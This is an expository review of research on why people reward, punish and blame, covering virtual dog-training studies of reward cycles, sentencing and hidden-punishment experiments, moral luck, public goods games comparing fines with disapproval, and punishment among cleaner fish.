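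When a task involves only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners end up doing what the teacher rewards. Researchers therefore need a task with several steps to tell which learner a teacher's feedback suits.

### The dog that never goes indoors

Suppose a dog is three steps from its house, and its owner wants it to go inside. She gives it a reward of 1 for each step toward the house and 0 for each step back. An action-signaling dog will soon go inside.

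A reward-maximizing dog with γ = 0.9 compares the options differently. Walking straight in earns it

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71,

after which the session is over. If it steps forward and back forever, it earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

So the dog paces up and down outside the house. (It can do a little better, about 5.74, by first walking to within one step of the door and pacing there.) Stepping backward earns nothing, but it lets the dog earn the reward for stepping forward again. A loop like this, which returns the learner to where it started with a net gain, is called a *positive reward cycle*.

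The owner could break the cycle by punishing backward steps. If each one costs the dog 1, pacing is worth only

(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.53,

and the dog does better to go in. A mild punishment is not enough. One step from the door, the dog can have 1 by going in, or turn back and earn 0.9 − b over the next two moves, where b is the punishment for stepping back, and then face the same choice again. Turning back is the better option until b exceeds 0.71. The owner could instead stop rewarding the steps along the way, or make the last one worth nearly five times as much as the others.

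Teachers therefore need to avoid such cycles, or remove them once the dog exploits them, only if they expect the dog to maximize reward rather than interpret their feedback.

### What people did with virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues tested this online with a drawing of a garden, shown as a grid of nine tiles. A dog started at the bottom left and had to reach the house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, four steps in all, without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

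In the first experiment, 39 people (after one exclusion) each saw 24 dogs make one move, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of these responses to nothing at all. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises. The researchers used these answers to check each person's feedback for cycles of moves that the person would expect a dog to like, and found at least one for 36 of the 39.

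The most elaborate loop led the dog along three path tiles, down through the garden and back to the start. A teacher who rewarded every correct step and punished every wrong one would give four rewards and two punishments per loop. On average, people's feedback over the loop added up to 1.20, where one biscuit counts as 1.

However, only about 15 people gave feedback that closely matched the action-signaling pattern. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, as if to signal that the path was allowed and the garden was not. Neither model predicted this feedback, although it also creates cycles, since a dog can collect rewards by walking back and forth on the path. These people had mostly understood the task, since all but five mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn.

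Putting scoldings and biscuits on the same scale could confuse the results, because people may naturally treat a scolding as a message and a biscuit as a reward. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half using a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half a purely verbal one (from harsh scolding to strong praise). By the same test, 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group created a cycle.

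The second set of experiments tested whether teachers start with generous rewards and withdraw them once the learner improves, as animal trainers often do. Each person taught one dog over several imaginary days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve whatever feedback it received, but people believed it was responding to them. In one version, the dog walked the six-step loop through the garden after two perfect days, and the 37 participants still gave the loop an average total of 0.67. In another version, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and the average total fell to 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

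So teachers weakened this cycle over time, which counts somewhat against the claim that they ignore incentives. But they kept rewarding the correct steps along the way, by 0.43 on average even in the longer version, and Ho and colleagues point out that other cycles may have remained. We would also expect the decline if teachers were giving information, since a dog that already knows the way needs less of it.

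The third set of experiments is the most informative, because the dogs actually learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a learner over ten days, and each person's learner ran one of six learning programs. Two programs were action-signaling, and the other four were reward-maximizing. The reward-maximizing programs either learned habits by trial and error or planned ahead using a map of the garden. In one experiment, the dogs made a random move a fifth of the time, and in another they never did. The third experiment replaced the dog with Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to get to the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

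People taught all of the learners to stay on the path. They also readily taught the action-signaling learners to finish the task, but mostly failed to teach this to the reward-maximizing learners, which walked back and forth collecting rewards. Those learners were able to learn the task, since in simulations all six programs learned it from an artificial teacher that punished steps backward or into the garden and rewarded only reaching the house.

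The human teachers watched the dogs exploit their rewards and did not correct them. They rewarded the reward-maximizing learners just as much for intermediate steps as they rewarded the others. In the experiment with exploring dogs, they gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead, which are the best at exploiting a cycle. Because those dogs were better at collecting feedback, they learned the task less well than the dogs that learned habits.

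These results make it very unlikely that people design their feedback well for a reward-maximizing learner, but they are weaker evidence about what people think they are doing. Someone who means biscuits purely as incentives could easily fail to foresee a cycle, then watch the dog pacing and not realize that the biscuits are causing it. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create such cycles by mistake.

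Teachers may also have expected the dog to have its own preferences, which the programs left out. In the three-step example, the owner rewards forward steps and ignores backward ones. The dog still goes straight in if it dislikes walking enough (a penalty above about 0.42 per step) or is impatient enough (a discount rate below about 0.62). A person used to real dogs might therefore give feedback that works as an incentive for them and fails only with a program that has no penalty for walking and discounts later rewards very little. This doesn't easily explain why people kept giving such feedback while they watched the program fail.

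### Punishments that take nothing away

If people think of punishment as information, they should expect it to work even when it does no harm. A punishment that took nothing away would not change a reward-maximizing learner's behavior.

*Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on how people judge and interpret punishment. People expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they consistently preferred it. They also looked for a message in a punishment and readily inferred one. They expected the recipient to learn more when the punisher's meaning was easier to infer.

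The last result distinguishes the information account from a theory that punishment works by hurting. Two fines of the same size should work equally well as incentives. But people who think of punishment as a message should expect someone who trampled a neighbor's flowerbed to learn more from a fine that comes from the neighbor than from one that arrives without explanation.

Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, asked whether different punishments send different messages. They distinguish *person-oriented* punishments, which aim to harm the wrongdoer, from *action-oriented* ones, which aim to undo what he did. If a boy paints on a wall, making him scrub it clean is action-oriented, while taking away his bicycle is person-oriented.

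In their first study, people thought recipients were more likely to change for the better after action-oriented punishments than after person-oriented ones. In the second study, people's predictions followed what the recipient believed about his punishment, rather than what the punisher had intended or what the punishment actually was. This makes it less likely that the first result arose only because people think those who impose action-oriented punishments are kinder, or because scrubbing a wall is itself good for a boy's character. In the third study, some recipients mistook a person-oriented punishment for an action-oriented one, or the reverse. Predictions again followed the recipients' beliefs, and people's judgments about what the recipients had learned statistically accounted for the effect.

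This makes the evidence from the Mentawai and American participants harder to interpret. They wanted victims repaid in kind, which looked like a concern for compensation. But if people think that undoing the harm teaches the offender more than suffering does, the participants may also have wanted repayment as a way to change him.

Punishment can send a message about the punisher instead of the offender's act. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a model in which people deciding whether to punish also consider what observers will conclude about the punisher's values and motives. In research described by MIT, observers judged the authority as well as the act, including how selfish and biased the authority was. A teacher who relies on being understood therefore takes a risk that someone who relies on pain does not, because the learner may already have a low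 opinion of the teacher.

### From training dogs to blaming people

The dog experiments show how people use reward and punishment when they are trying to teach, but leave open whether blame has the purpose, or the function, of teaching when people are angry. The most important limitation is that the researchers told participants to teach. In addition, a dog that walks on a flowerbed does nothing wrong and shows no ill will, so participants had no reason to resent it. They also knew that the dogs were not real, and the virtual shocks hurt nobody.

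These experiments do help explain how blame could work if it is a training signal. Most blame consists of words and looks, so the training-signal account needs mild punishments to be effective. A cross word has to outweigh whatever the wrongdoer gained if the learner is reward-maximizing, but it only has to be clear if the learner is action-signaling. The pattern also appeared with Alex, whose lesson about the carpet resembles the ordinary rules parents teach.

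But a good deal of moral blame concerns acts that the wrongdoer already knew were wrong, and the information account has trouble explaining it. Suppose someone who steals a wallet is 99 percent sure beforehand that the owner objects. By the formula above, the strongest possible punishment multiplies the odds by 7.4, from 99 to 1 to about 732 to 1. He is now 99.9 percent sure, so he has learned almost nothing from the punishment.

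The model cannot represent this thief, because an action-signaling learner always does what it thinks its teacher most probably wants, so it can be ignorant but not defiant. Philosophers have often been most interested in blame for defiance, and Strawson describes resentment as a response to ill will, not to a mistake about what other people would like. The simulated thief of MacGlashan and colleagues, who steals because stealing is rewarding and stops when it is not, seems closer to a real thief.

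A defender of the information account could say that the thief learns something else from blame, such as how much the theft hurt its victim, or that this victim will not tolerate it. Bystanders, especially children, may also have more to learn than he does. Or punishment may inform people who don't know the rule and deter those who do. Ho and colleagues accept that people may mix the two strategies in many settings. They also think feedback can work as a signal only because of how it feels. If the signals were arbitrary, a shock could just as well mean "correct" and a biscuit "incorrect", which hardly anyone would find natural.

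### What the people who receive feedback learn

In all of these studies, people either gave feedback to computer programs or predicted how someone else would respond to feedback. People could be wrong about how learners respond. For example, a parent may believe that a clear explanation works as well as taking away a toy, when their child responds only to losing the toy. Ho and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether learners recognize a teacher's rewards and punishments as communication.

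Some brain research has found that praise and money activate similar regions, which seems to favor the simpler view that people collect praise as they collect money. Ho and colleagues respond that the brain may represent both in the same way, although people learn from them differently. On this view, a person can enjoy a compliment as they enjoy food and also consider why they received it.

People appear to consider what a teacher believes about their ability when they interpret praise and criticism. In studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues describe, people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed. If a teacher who knows what you can do is delighted that you solved an easy problem, you may conclude that he expected little of you. A learner who simply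 collected praise would respond the same way in both cases, and so would the simple action-signaling learner, which considers only whether an act is correct. To produce the reversal, the action-signaling learner would need an extra assumption about what the teacher believes.

The evidence that the effects of teaching can last after rewards and punishments stop comes mainly from studies of children. In one study cited by Ho and colleagues (2017), children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had the vegetable put in front of them without a reward. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away some of the money they had won, and they still behaved accordingly two weeks later.

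A child who treated feedback only as a reward to collect should have stopped, so these results are evidence that children do more than that. But they don't show why the children continued. The children who ate the vegetable may have adopted the experimenter's taste, or may have got used to the vegetable because the rewards made them eat more of it. The boys may have come to enjoy giving, or concluded that adults expected it of them. To separate reward update from value feedback, an experimenter would have to show a child that the act leads to nothing else she wants, and see whether she still does it.

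In research on motivation that Ho and colleagues discuss, people became less interested in an activity for its own sake if they took a reward as an attempt to control them, and more interested if they took it as information that they were doing well. This fits the idea that people sort feedback by what they think it is for.

Home studies of mothers and children support the same conclusion. Four- and five-year-olds often kept their mothers' rules about tidying up or leaving certain toys alone when their mothers were out of the room, while two- and three-year-olds did so much less often. Children who needed constant reward and punishment did not adopt the rules, while those who adopted them tended to receive mild, occasional feedback. Ho and colleagues read this as a sign that children process a teacher's messages separately from ordinary rewards. But a child who readily adopts rules gives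 her mother less reason to scold, so the mild feedback may be a result of the child's good behavior rather than its cause.

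## Laboratory experiments on why people punish and what it changes

Ho and colleagues told participants in the dog experiments to teach, so those experiments could not show what people want when they punish of their own accord. Researchers study those motives by varying facts that would matter to someone trying to prevent future offenses but not to someone trying to give the offender what he deserves.

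### Sentences that follow desert

How often offenders get caught is one such fact. Hoarding toys was worth 2 more to the girl than sharing them, so if her father catches a fraction p of her hoarding, each scolding has to reduce her payoff by more than 2/p to deter her. The threshold is 2 if he catches all of it, 4 if he catches half and 20 if he catches a tenth. Someone who punishes only to deter should therefore be much harsher about offenses that usually go unnoticed, while someone who cares only about desert has no reason to be, since the act is equally bad either way.

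In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) used this reasoning in three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 336 students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment on a scale from 1 to 7. The crime was either fairly mild, such as embezzling from an employer, or worse, such as illegally dumping toxic waste to increase profits. The researchers separately varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, since a sentence that nobody hears about cannot deter other people.

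| | Little need for deterrence | Great need for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Milder crime | 4.09 | 4.17 |
| Worse crime | 5.34 | 5.46 |

The worse crimes raised the average sentence from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The need for deterrence made no measurable difference.

The second experiment (329 students) checked whether students had overlooked the information about detection and publicity. They had noticed it, but their sentences again depended only on the seriousness of the crime and the wrongdoer's reasons for committing it. The researchers then explained the two philosophies of punishment, desert and deterrence, to 96 of the students and had them sentence the same offender according to each. Sentences based on desert averaged 3.7, almost the same as the students' original 3.8. Sentences based on deterrence rose to 4.8, but they rose whether or not the crime was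 hard to detect. The students seem to have taken deterrence to mean punishing more harshly.

In the third experiment, 351 students said how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and how much into preventing similar crimes. They favored prevention, by 5.5 to 4.2 on a 7-point scale, but the difficulty of detecting the crime again had no effect on the sentences they gave the embezzler. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected what those laws implied. "People don't seem to know why they punish," he told Science News (*Why people punish*), after a study of mock jurors who seemed to punish for retribution.

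Another reason to punish is to keep a dangerous person away from possible victims. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tested whether people punish for this reason. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offenses, but not to offenders who were more likely to commit similar offenses again.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people work out how much punishment would deter, but weaker evidence about the function of punishing. Seriousness, which the researchers treated as a matter of desert, also matters for training, because changing someone's behavior is worth more when it prevents the dumping of toxic waste than when it prevents a small theft. A disposition to train others could therefore make people angrier about more harmful acts. The students' indifference to how often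 offences are detected is harder to reconcile with a training function. But our ancestors would seldom have known what share of thefts went unnoticed, so selection may have had little chance to make anger depend on it.

### Punishment that its target never discovers

The students gave up nothing to punish the people in these stories, and any punishment they chose could have served both purposes. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) had people pay to punish others and sometimes made it impossible for the punishment to teach anyone anything.

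In their game, two players can each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee. The experimenters multiply the money by a number from 2 to 6, and the trustee then returns none, a quarter or half of what he received from one of the two. One of those two players may then punish the trustee, who loses 0.20 francs for every 0.10 the punisher spends. In the open condition, the trustee learns from a message whether he was punished. In the hidden condition, he gets no message, and he cannot work it out from his earnings because he does not know how much he started with.

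The 111 men who acted as punishers each played 54 one-shot games. They had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment. They still paid for hidden punishment, and paid more when the trustee had returned nothing than when he had returned a fair share. Punishers who had been cheated themselves did this more strongly than those who had seen someone else cheated.

Some of these men paid to punish trustees who would never find out, so they weren't only trying to teach the trustee a lesson. They punished less when a computer had decided how much the trustee returned, which suggests they weren't just trying to even out the money either. They also punished unfair trustees more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, so they seem to have wanted the trustee to lose money and to know why.

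The men themselves rated deterrence as a stronger reason for their punishment than retribution (3.06 versus 1.75 on a 5-point scale). Men who rated deterrence higher also spent more extra money on open punishment, but retribution ratings did not predict how much a man spent on hidden punishment.

The Yale study of young children, by Julia Marshall, Daniel Yudkin and Molly Crockett (2021), made a similar comparison. According to Neuroscience News, 251 children watched a video of a child tearing up another child's drawing. They could have the culprit's iPad locked away, but only if their own was locked away too. When the culprit would not be told the reason, 26 percent of the children still punished him, so many children punished for some reason other than teaching. When he would be told, children were "24% more likely" to punish, which could mean about 32 percent of them if the increase is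 relative, or about 50 percent if it is in percentage points.

People who want to get even do not always want retribution. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six one-shot games in which another player could steal 20 pence. The participant could then pay 10 pence to destroy some of that player's money, usually 30 pence. The games differed to separate possible motives. In one, a computer decided whether the other player stole, in another, the thief was still poorer than the victim after the theft, and in a third, the victim was someone other than the participant.

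Someone who punishes to protect himself from future thefts should punish every deliberate theft from himself but not thefts chosen by the computer. Only 15 people did exactly that. Another 24 did this and also punished theft from somebody else, as if to enforce a rule. 265 people punished only thefts that left the thief richer than the victim, and 873 never punished at all. About 40 percent of people fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined beforehand.

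This suggests that more punishers are motivated by inequality than by a wish to change behavior. However, nobody can benefit from a thief's improvement in a one-shot game, so the people who most wanted to improve someone's behavior had good reason to keep their 10 pence. Requiring an exact match across twelve decisions is also a strict test, and 38 percent of participants did not believe that their choices had real consequences for others.

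### What would count against a training function

All these experiments show that people punish for reasons other than teaching. That does not refute the training-signal account, because a punisher who only wants revenge can still train a thief. The account can also explain why people punish even when the offender won't notice. In ordinary life, people normally notice when they lose food or get hit, so selection would not have favored checking first whether an offender would notice.

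If defenders of the account rely too much on that reply, no experiment could count against it. They would claim support if people respond to whether punishment can teach, and could blame the strangeness of the laboratory if people do not. A fair test has to use a cue that our ancestors would have had.

In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen and colleagues (2012) suggest a test of the account that people evolved to punish because of its effect on offenders and onlookers. Punishment can reset an exploiter's regard for others, they point out, only as far as the punisher can monitor him. If the account is right, people should prefer another response to an offender they won't be able to watch, such as avoiding him or winning him over. Finding that people were just as eager to punish him would count against the account. Finding that punishment in everyday conditions had no effect on offenders or onlookers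 would count against it even more, because selection could not then have favored punishing for that effect.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, tested another cue, how the offender treats the punisher. They propose that people punish wrongs against strangers because, in a small community, someone who mistreats another person may later mistreat them. If so, punishers should care about how the offender treats a stranger mainly as evidence of how the offender would treat them.

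In the first study, 119 people played a dictator game with $10 to divide and a third player who could pay to punish the dictator. Each dictator also made a series of choices between money for himself and money for each of the other two players, which showed how much he valued them. Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the punisher less (a correlation of 0.43), so a punisher could learn something about how the dictator would treat him from how the dictator treated the recipient. Punishers made this inference and punished more when they thought the dictator valued them less.

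The second study compared punishers who knew only how the dictator had treated other people with punishers who also knew how he had treated them personally. The first group punished him for treating others badly. In the second group, punishment depended on how he had treated the punisher, and the effect of how he had treated the other person was about a seventh as large and not statistically significant. Krasnow and colleagues argue that people who punished to advertise their fairness would have done the opposite, because a punisher who has been treated well can best show impartiality by punishing on someone else's behalf.

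People directed their punishment at those most likely to mistreat them, as the training-signal account requires. But this result does not favor training over simple revenge, because someone who only wanted to get even would also care more about a wrong done to himself. The small, uncertain effect of the stranger's treatment is still compatible with some concern for strangers, particularly in a game where a punisher had only 50 cents to spend.

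### Punishing accidents

Suppose two neighbors each forget a pan on the stove. One ruins the pan, and the other burns down the shed next door. Most people would punish the second more severely, although both were equally forgetful. Philosophers call this *moral luck*. If blame exists to improve choices, letting luck affect it seems wasteful, because both made the same choice.

Fiery Cushman, Anna Dreber, Ying Wang and Jay Costa (2009) used a "trembling hand" game, in which a player's intention and the result can differ. The first player divides $10 with the second by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gives a selfish division, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but any die can produce any of the three results. The second player can tell from the choice of die what the first was trying to do, and can then add to or subtract from the first player's money.

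The second players responded to the choice of die, more to a selfish choice than to a generous one. But they also responded substantially to how the die landed, so a first player who had tried to be fair could lose money because of an unlucky roll. Comparisons with control conditions suggested that people hold someone accountable for a bad accidental result when that person had at least some control over the division.

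Justin Martin and Cushman explain this pattern in "The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck" by arguing that punishment is sensitive to outcomes because punishing outcomes can be an effective way to teach. Psychologists have usually treated moral luck as a mistake. On one view, a bad outcome makes people think worse of the person's state of mind, so they decide that the man who burned down the shed must have been especially careless. On another, they punish him because the outcome upsets them. Martin and Cushman accept that both views have good evidence, but point out that neither explains why accidental outcomes affect punishment more than they affect other moral judgments.

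A small calculation shows when this could be true. A boy plays with a ball near a window. He breaks the window in half of his games if he is careless and in a tenth of them if he is careful. Being careful makes a game less fun, so it is worth 1 less to him. His father can either punish him for every broken window or judge after each game whether the boy was careless, and punish him if he thinks so. The penalty is s, and the father's judgment is right with probability a.

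| What the father punishes | Average penalty if careless | Average penalty if careful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken windows | 0.5s | 0.1s | 0.4s |
| What he judges to be carelessness | as | (1 − a)s | (2a − 1)s |

The boy learns to be careful if the difference is greater than 1. Punishing broken windows therefore works with a penalty above 2.5. It also works better than punishing carelessness when the father's judgments are right less than 70 percent of the time (2a − 1 < 0.4). An excuse such as "I didn't mean to" makes those judgments less reliable, because a careless boy can say it as easily as a careful one. They can both see a broken window, so the boy can also more easily work out what he is being punished for.

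The same reasoning explains why control matters. If the wind were as likely as the boy to break the window, punishing him when it broke would teach him nothing. In Crockett and colleagues' game, punishers punished trustees less when a computer had set the amount returned. Claessens and colleagues found only 11 people who punished every theft from themselves, including those the computer chose, and no other thefts. People seem to distinguish outcomes that someone could have influenced from those he could not.

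The trembling hand game itself gives one of several reasons to doubt that moral luck exists because it teaches. The second player could see which die the first had chosen, so a was close to 1, and the calculation then favors punishing the choice. Punishing an unlucky roll of the fair die could only discourage the first player from using it. A defender of the theory can reply that people bring to the laboratory a habit suited to a world where intentions are hard to see. This is plausible, but the same reply was used to explain hidden punishment, and it means that the experiment that was supposed to support the theory cannot count against it.

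A selfish roll also leaves the first player with more money than the second, who may simply want to reduce the gap. In the study by Claessens and colleagues, many punishers responded to such gaps. The control conditions of the trembling hand game suggest that inequality is not the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part of it.

Punishing outcomes is a slow way to teach if accidents are rare. If a boy breaks a window in only one careless game out of fifty, he enjoys the other forty-nine without consequence and learns from them that carelessness is fine. When he is finally punished, he may put it down to bad luck. A father who can see the carelessness does better to respond to that. People can often see how someone acted, and can easily tell, for example, whether he threw a cup or dropped it.

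The theory explains one pattern that rival theories have trouble explaining. In a related experiment from 2015, Martin and Cushman compared decisions to punish a partner with decisions to leave him. Outcomes had more influence on punishing, and intentions had more influence on leaving. We would expect this if people punish to change a partner and leave to avoid a bad one, since someone who meant well but did harm may be worth keeping and correcting. But if bad outcomes simply made people angry, they might also punish more while still calmly judging the partner to be a decent person. To account for societies that give little weight to intentions, the theory would also need evidence that intentions are harder to judge there, or that accidents are easier to prevent.

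### Fines and frowns over forty rounds

Premise 2 of the training-signal account requires punishment to change what people do, whatever the punisher's motive. Economists usually study this with a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common fund. The experimenters increase the fund and divide it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping their money.

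Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play this game in groups of four. Each student had 20 units of money per round, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. They played six rounds in which they could pay to punish one another and six in which they could not. Each unit a student spent on punishment took three from the person punished. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, so any improvement in a punished player's behavior would benefit strangers and not the punisher.

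Most students punished someone at least once, usually for contributing less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. In the last round with punishment, about three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

Fines changed behavior, but a fine also expresses disapproval. Several later experiments found that people contributed more when others could only express disapproval, not take money from them. If disapproval alone works, blame could train people without making anyone worse off. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, suspected that the earlier experiments had been too short to show people learning to ignore disapproval. They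 ran the game for 40 rounds with 224 Canadian students in 56 groups of four.

The groups stayed the same throughout, and players knew one another only by number. Each began every round with 20 laboratory dollars and received 0.40 for each dollar that anyone contributed. What happened after each round depended on the group's condition:

- In 16 groups, players could pay to fine one another. Each dollar spent took away 10 percent of the other player's earnings for that round.
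- In 14 groups, players could send one another up to 10 points of disapproval, which had no effect on earnings.
- In another 14 groups, players recorded the same points privately, and nobody else saw them.
- In the remaining 12 groups, players simply went on to the next round.

Under these rules, fines could make free riding unprofitable. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps his 20 and the others contribute theirs, he gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, which is 12 more. But if each of the other three spends one dollar on fining him, he loses 30 percent of his 44 and ends up with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. If the others can only express disapproval, he keeps the 44 however many disapproval points they give him.

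In the early rounds, contributions rose at almost the same rate whether players could use fines or public disapproval. They kept rising with fines, but with disapproval they peaked in round 7 and then declined. The table gives the differences between conditions in dollars per player per round, so its figures are a quarter of the group differences that Sparks and colleagues report.

| Difference in contributions | Rounds 1–7 | Rounds 34–40 | All rounds |
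|---|---|---|---|
| Fines compared with public disapproval | +1.3 | +8.2 | +5.0 |
| Fines compared with no feedback | +3.3 | +7.9 | +5.4 |
| Public disapproval compared with no feedback | +2.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

None of the early differences in the table is statistically significant. In the last seven rounds, players who could fine one another contributed about 8 dollars more out of 20 than those who could only disapprove, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. By then, disapproval had no measurable advantage over no feedback.

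In one control condition, players who recorded their disapproval privately contributed the most in the early rounds, even more than those who could use fines, and their contributions barely fell. This was very strange because nobody saw those points, so they could not have influenced anyone else. Sparks and colleagues found that the high contributions came from the first seven groups to take part, while the last seven resembled the groups with public disapproval or no feedback. They suspect a fluke, which is reasonable, but it shows how much groups can differ by chance. The late advantage of fines over public disapproval is too large to dismiss as this kind of chance variation. The early benefit of disapproval, which was never statistically significant, may not be real.

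The private points also show that a common kind of evidence for premise 2, an increase in contributions after punishment, is not enough to establish that the punishment worked. Players who received more public disapproval changed their contributions more in the next round, but so did players who received more private disapproval, which they never saw. The relationship was stronger for private disapproval. This is probably because people who contribute unusually little in one round tend to return to their normal level in the next, with or without a rebuke. Claessens and colleagues also note that, across many studies, people cooperate more when punishment is possible, but being punished does not consistently stop a cheat from cheating again.

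The better evidence comes from comparing groups that can punish with groups that cannot, which measures the effect of the threat as well as the punishment. Many groups in the study by Sparks and colleagues used few fines or none in later rounds, yet their members kept contributing. These players may have learned from a few early fines or worked out from the rules what would happen if they stopped contributing. Both explanations fit the claim that people respond to expected consequences, but only the first involves learning from feedback. Players who could only express disapproval did so more and more as contributions fell.

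Premise 3, that judging must bring a gain, gets only partial support. In the first seven rounds, groups with fines earned about 19 dollars less per round than groups with public disapproval, because a fine takes money from both the punisher and the punished. In the last seven rounds, the groups with fines earned about 7 dollars more, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even groups whose members stayed the same and met forty times had not clearly begun to profit from punishing, let alone recovered their early losses.

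### Blame that takes nothing from the blamed

Sparks and colleagues think people dislike disapproval because it usually comes before something worse, such as losing a friend, getting less help or being hit. They compare it to a warning, which people eventually ignore if nothing ever follows. The toy example instead assumed that the father's angry voice was unpleasant in itself, so it always took 4 from the girl. If his voice is unpleasant only because of what she expects to follow, its effect can wear off.

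Suppose that a batch of disapproval points initially feels to a free rider like a loss of 16 dollars, more than the 12 he gains by keeping his money. Under the update rule, each time nothing follows, he revises his estimate of the harm by a tenth of the error. The estimate falls to 14.4, then 13.0, then 11.7, so after three batches free riding seems better to him again. An occasional fine would raise the estimate, which may be why Sparks and colleagues recommend sometimes following warnings with sanctions. They cite earlier experiments in which groups that could use both disapproval and fines cooperated more or ended up better off than groups that could use only one.

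For about seven rounds, the players behaved as though disapproval could work without doing harm, which is what the people questioned by Sarin and colleagues expected. But a message can change people's behavior only if they learn something new from it or it gives them a reason to care. The experimenters had already explained that the group would earn most if everyone contributed everything. After a few rounds, a free rider learned nothing new from more disapproval, and he had a clear reason to keep free riding.

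The experiment is therefore a good test of disapproval as an incentive for people who already know what others want, but a poor test of it as teaching, because the players had little left to learn. It also differs considerably from ordinary moral blame. The points came from strangers behind a screen who did not explain why keeping the money was wrong, and the players would never have to face one another afterwards. Sparks and colleagues expect people to take longer to ignore angry words or faces, which have often come before real trouble in everyday life.

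Outside a laboratory, blame usually carries some chance of further consequences. A colleague who complains about an interruption can also stop sharing her ideas, and a father who scolds can take away the toys. Judging by this experiment, the effect of blame on someone who already knows the rule depends largely on the chance that the critic will do more than complain. That effect should fade fastest when the blamed person stands to gain most from the act and has the clearest evidence that his critics will do nothing more.

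## Evidence from animals, a day-care fine and social media

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who could punish whom, how much each would lose by it and what everyone knew. Sanctions outside the laboratory seldom have such clear rules. Some animals punish one another without any instruction, and people respond to fines and approval in ordinary life.

### Cleaner fish

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse lives on coral reefs and eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat the clients' mucus, but a client often leaves when a cleaner bites some off. Cleaners sometimes work in pairs, a larger male with a smaller female. If she takes mucus and the client swims away, he loses his meal too, and he often chases her.

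Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, studied eight male-female pairs in aquaria, with acrylic plates in place of clients. Each plate held prawn, which the fish preferred, and fish flake. The experimenters removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the females had caused the plate to be removed. When the plate came back a minute later, the chased females were less likely to eat prawn and ate more flake per piece of prawn, and the males got more food. When a partition stopped the males from chasing, females that had eaten prawn showed no measurable change in behavior, and the males got no extra food.

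The partition makes this good evidence about cause. Without it, one might suspect that a female left the prawn alone the second time only because she had just eaten some. The researchers call the chase third-party punishment because on the reef the female bites the client, not the male. But the male loses food as well, so he has a stake in what she does. The experiment cannot show whether males inherit the readiness to chase or learn it from the extra food.

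The effect of punishment wears off quickly. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012), by the same researchers, tested 24 females, each paired separately with her usual male partner and with a stranger of about the same size. The harder a male chased a female that had cheated, the less likely she was to cheat a minute later, but the researchers found no effect after 30 to 60 minutes. A brief effect may be enough for the male, because cleaners have about 2,300 interactions with clients a day, or roughly three a minute over twelve hours of daylight.

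Male strangers chased females more than their usual partners did, and females ate more flake per piece of prawn when paired with strangers. If males chased females only to train them, one might expect them to put more effort into a partner they will keep meeting. Raihani and colleagues suggest that cheating by a male's usual partner harms him less because she may turn the extra food into eggs. They also consider that a male may be establishing dominance over a newcomer. Males also punish females more harshly when they are close to their own size, and such females can change sex and become rivals. Females do not punish males.

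Males also seem to adjust the punishment to their loss. According to Discover's *The Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, they chased females for longer after losing a plate with more flakes on it, and females were less likely to cheat again after a harsher punishment.

Females still seem to cheat sooner when the male cannot see them. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, let females feed from a plate while the male waited behind a clear or an opaque partition. Females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before taking prawn if he could see them and 3.6 if he could not. The difference was larger for females with more punitive males. However, the opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may just have responded to his absence.

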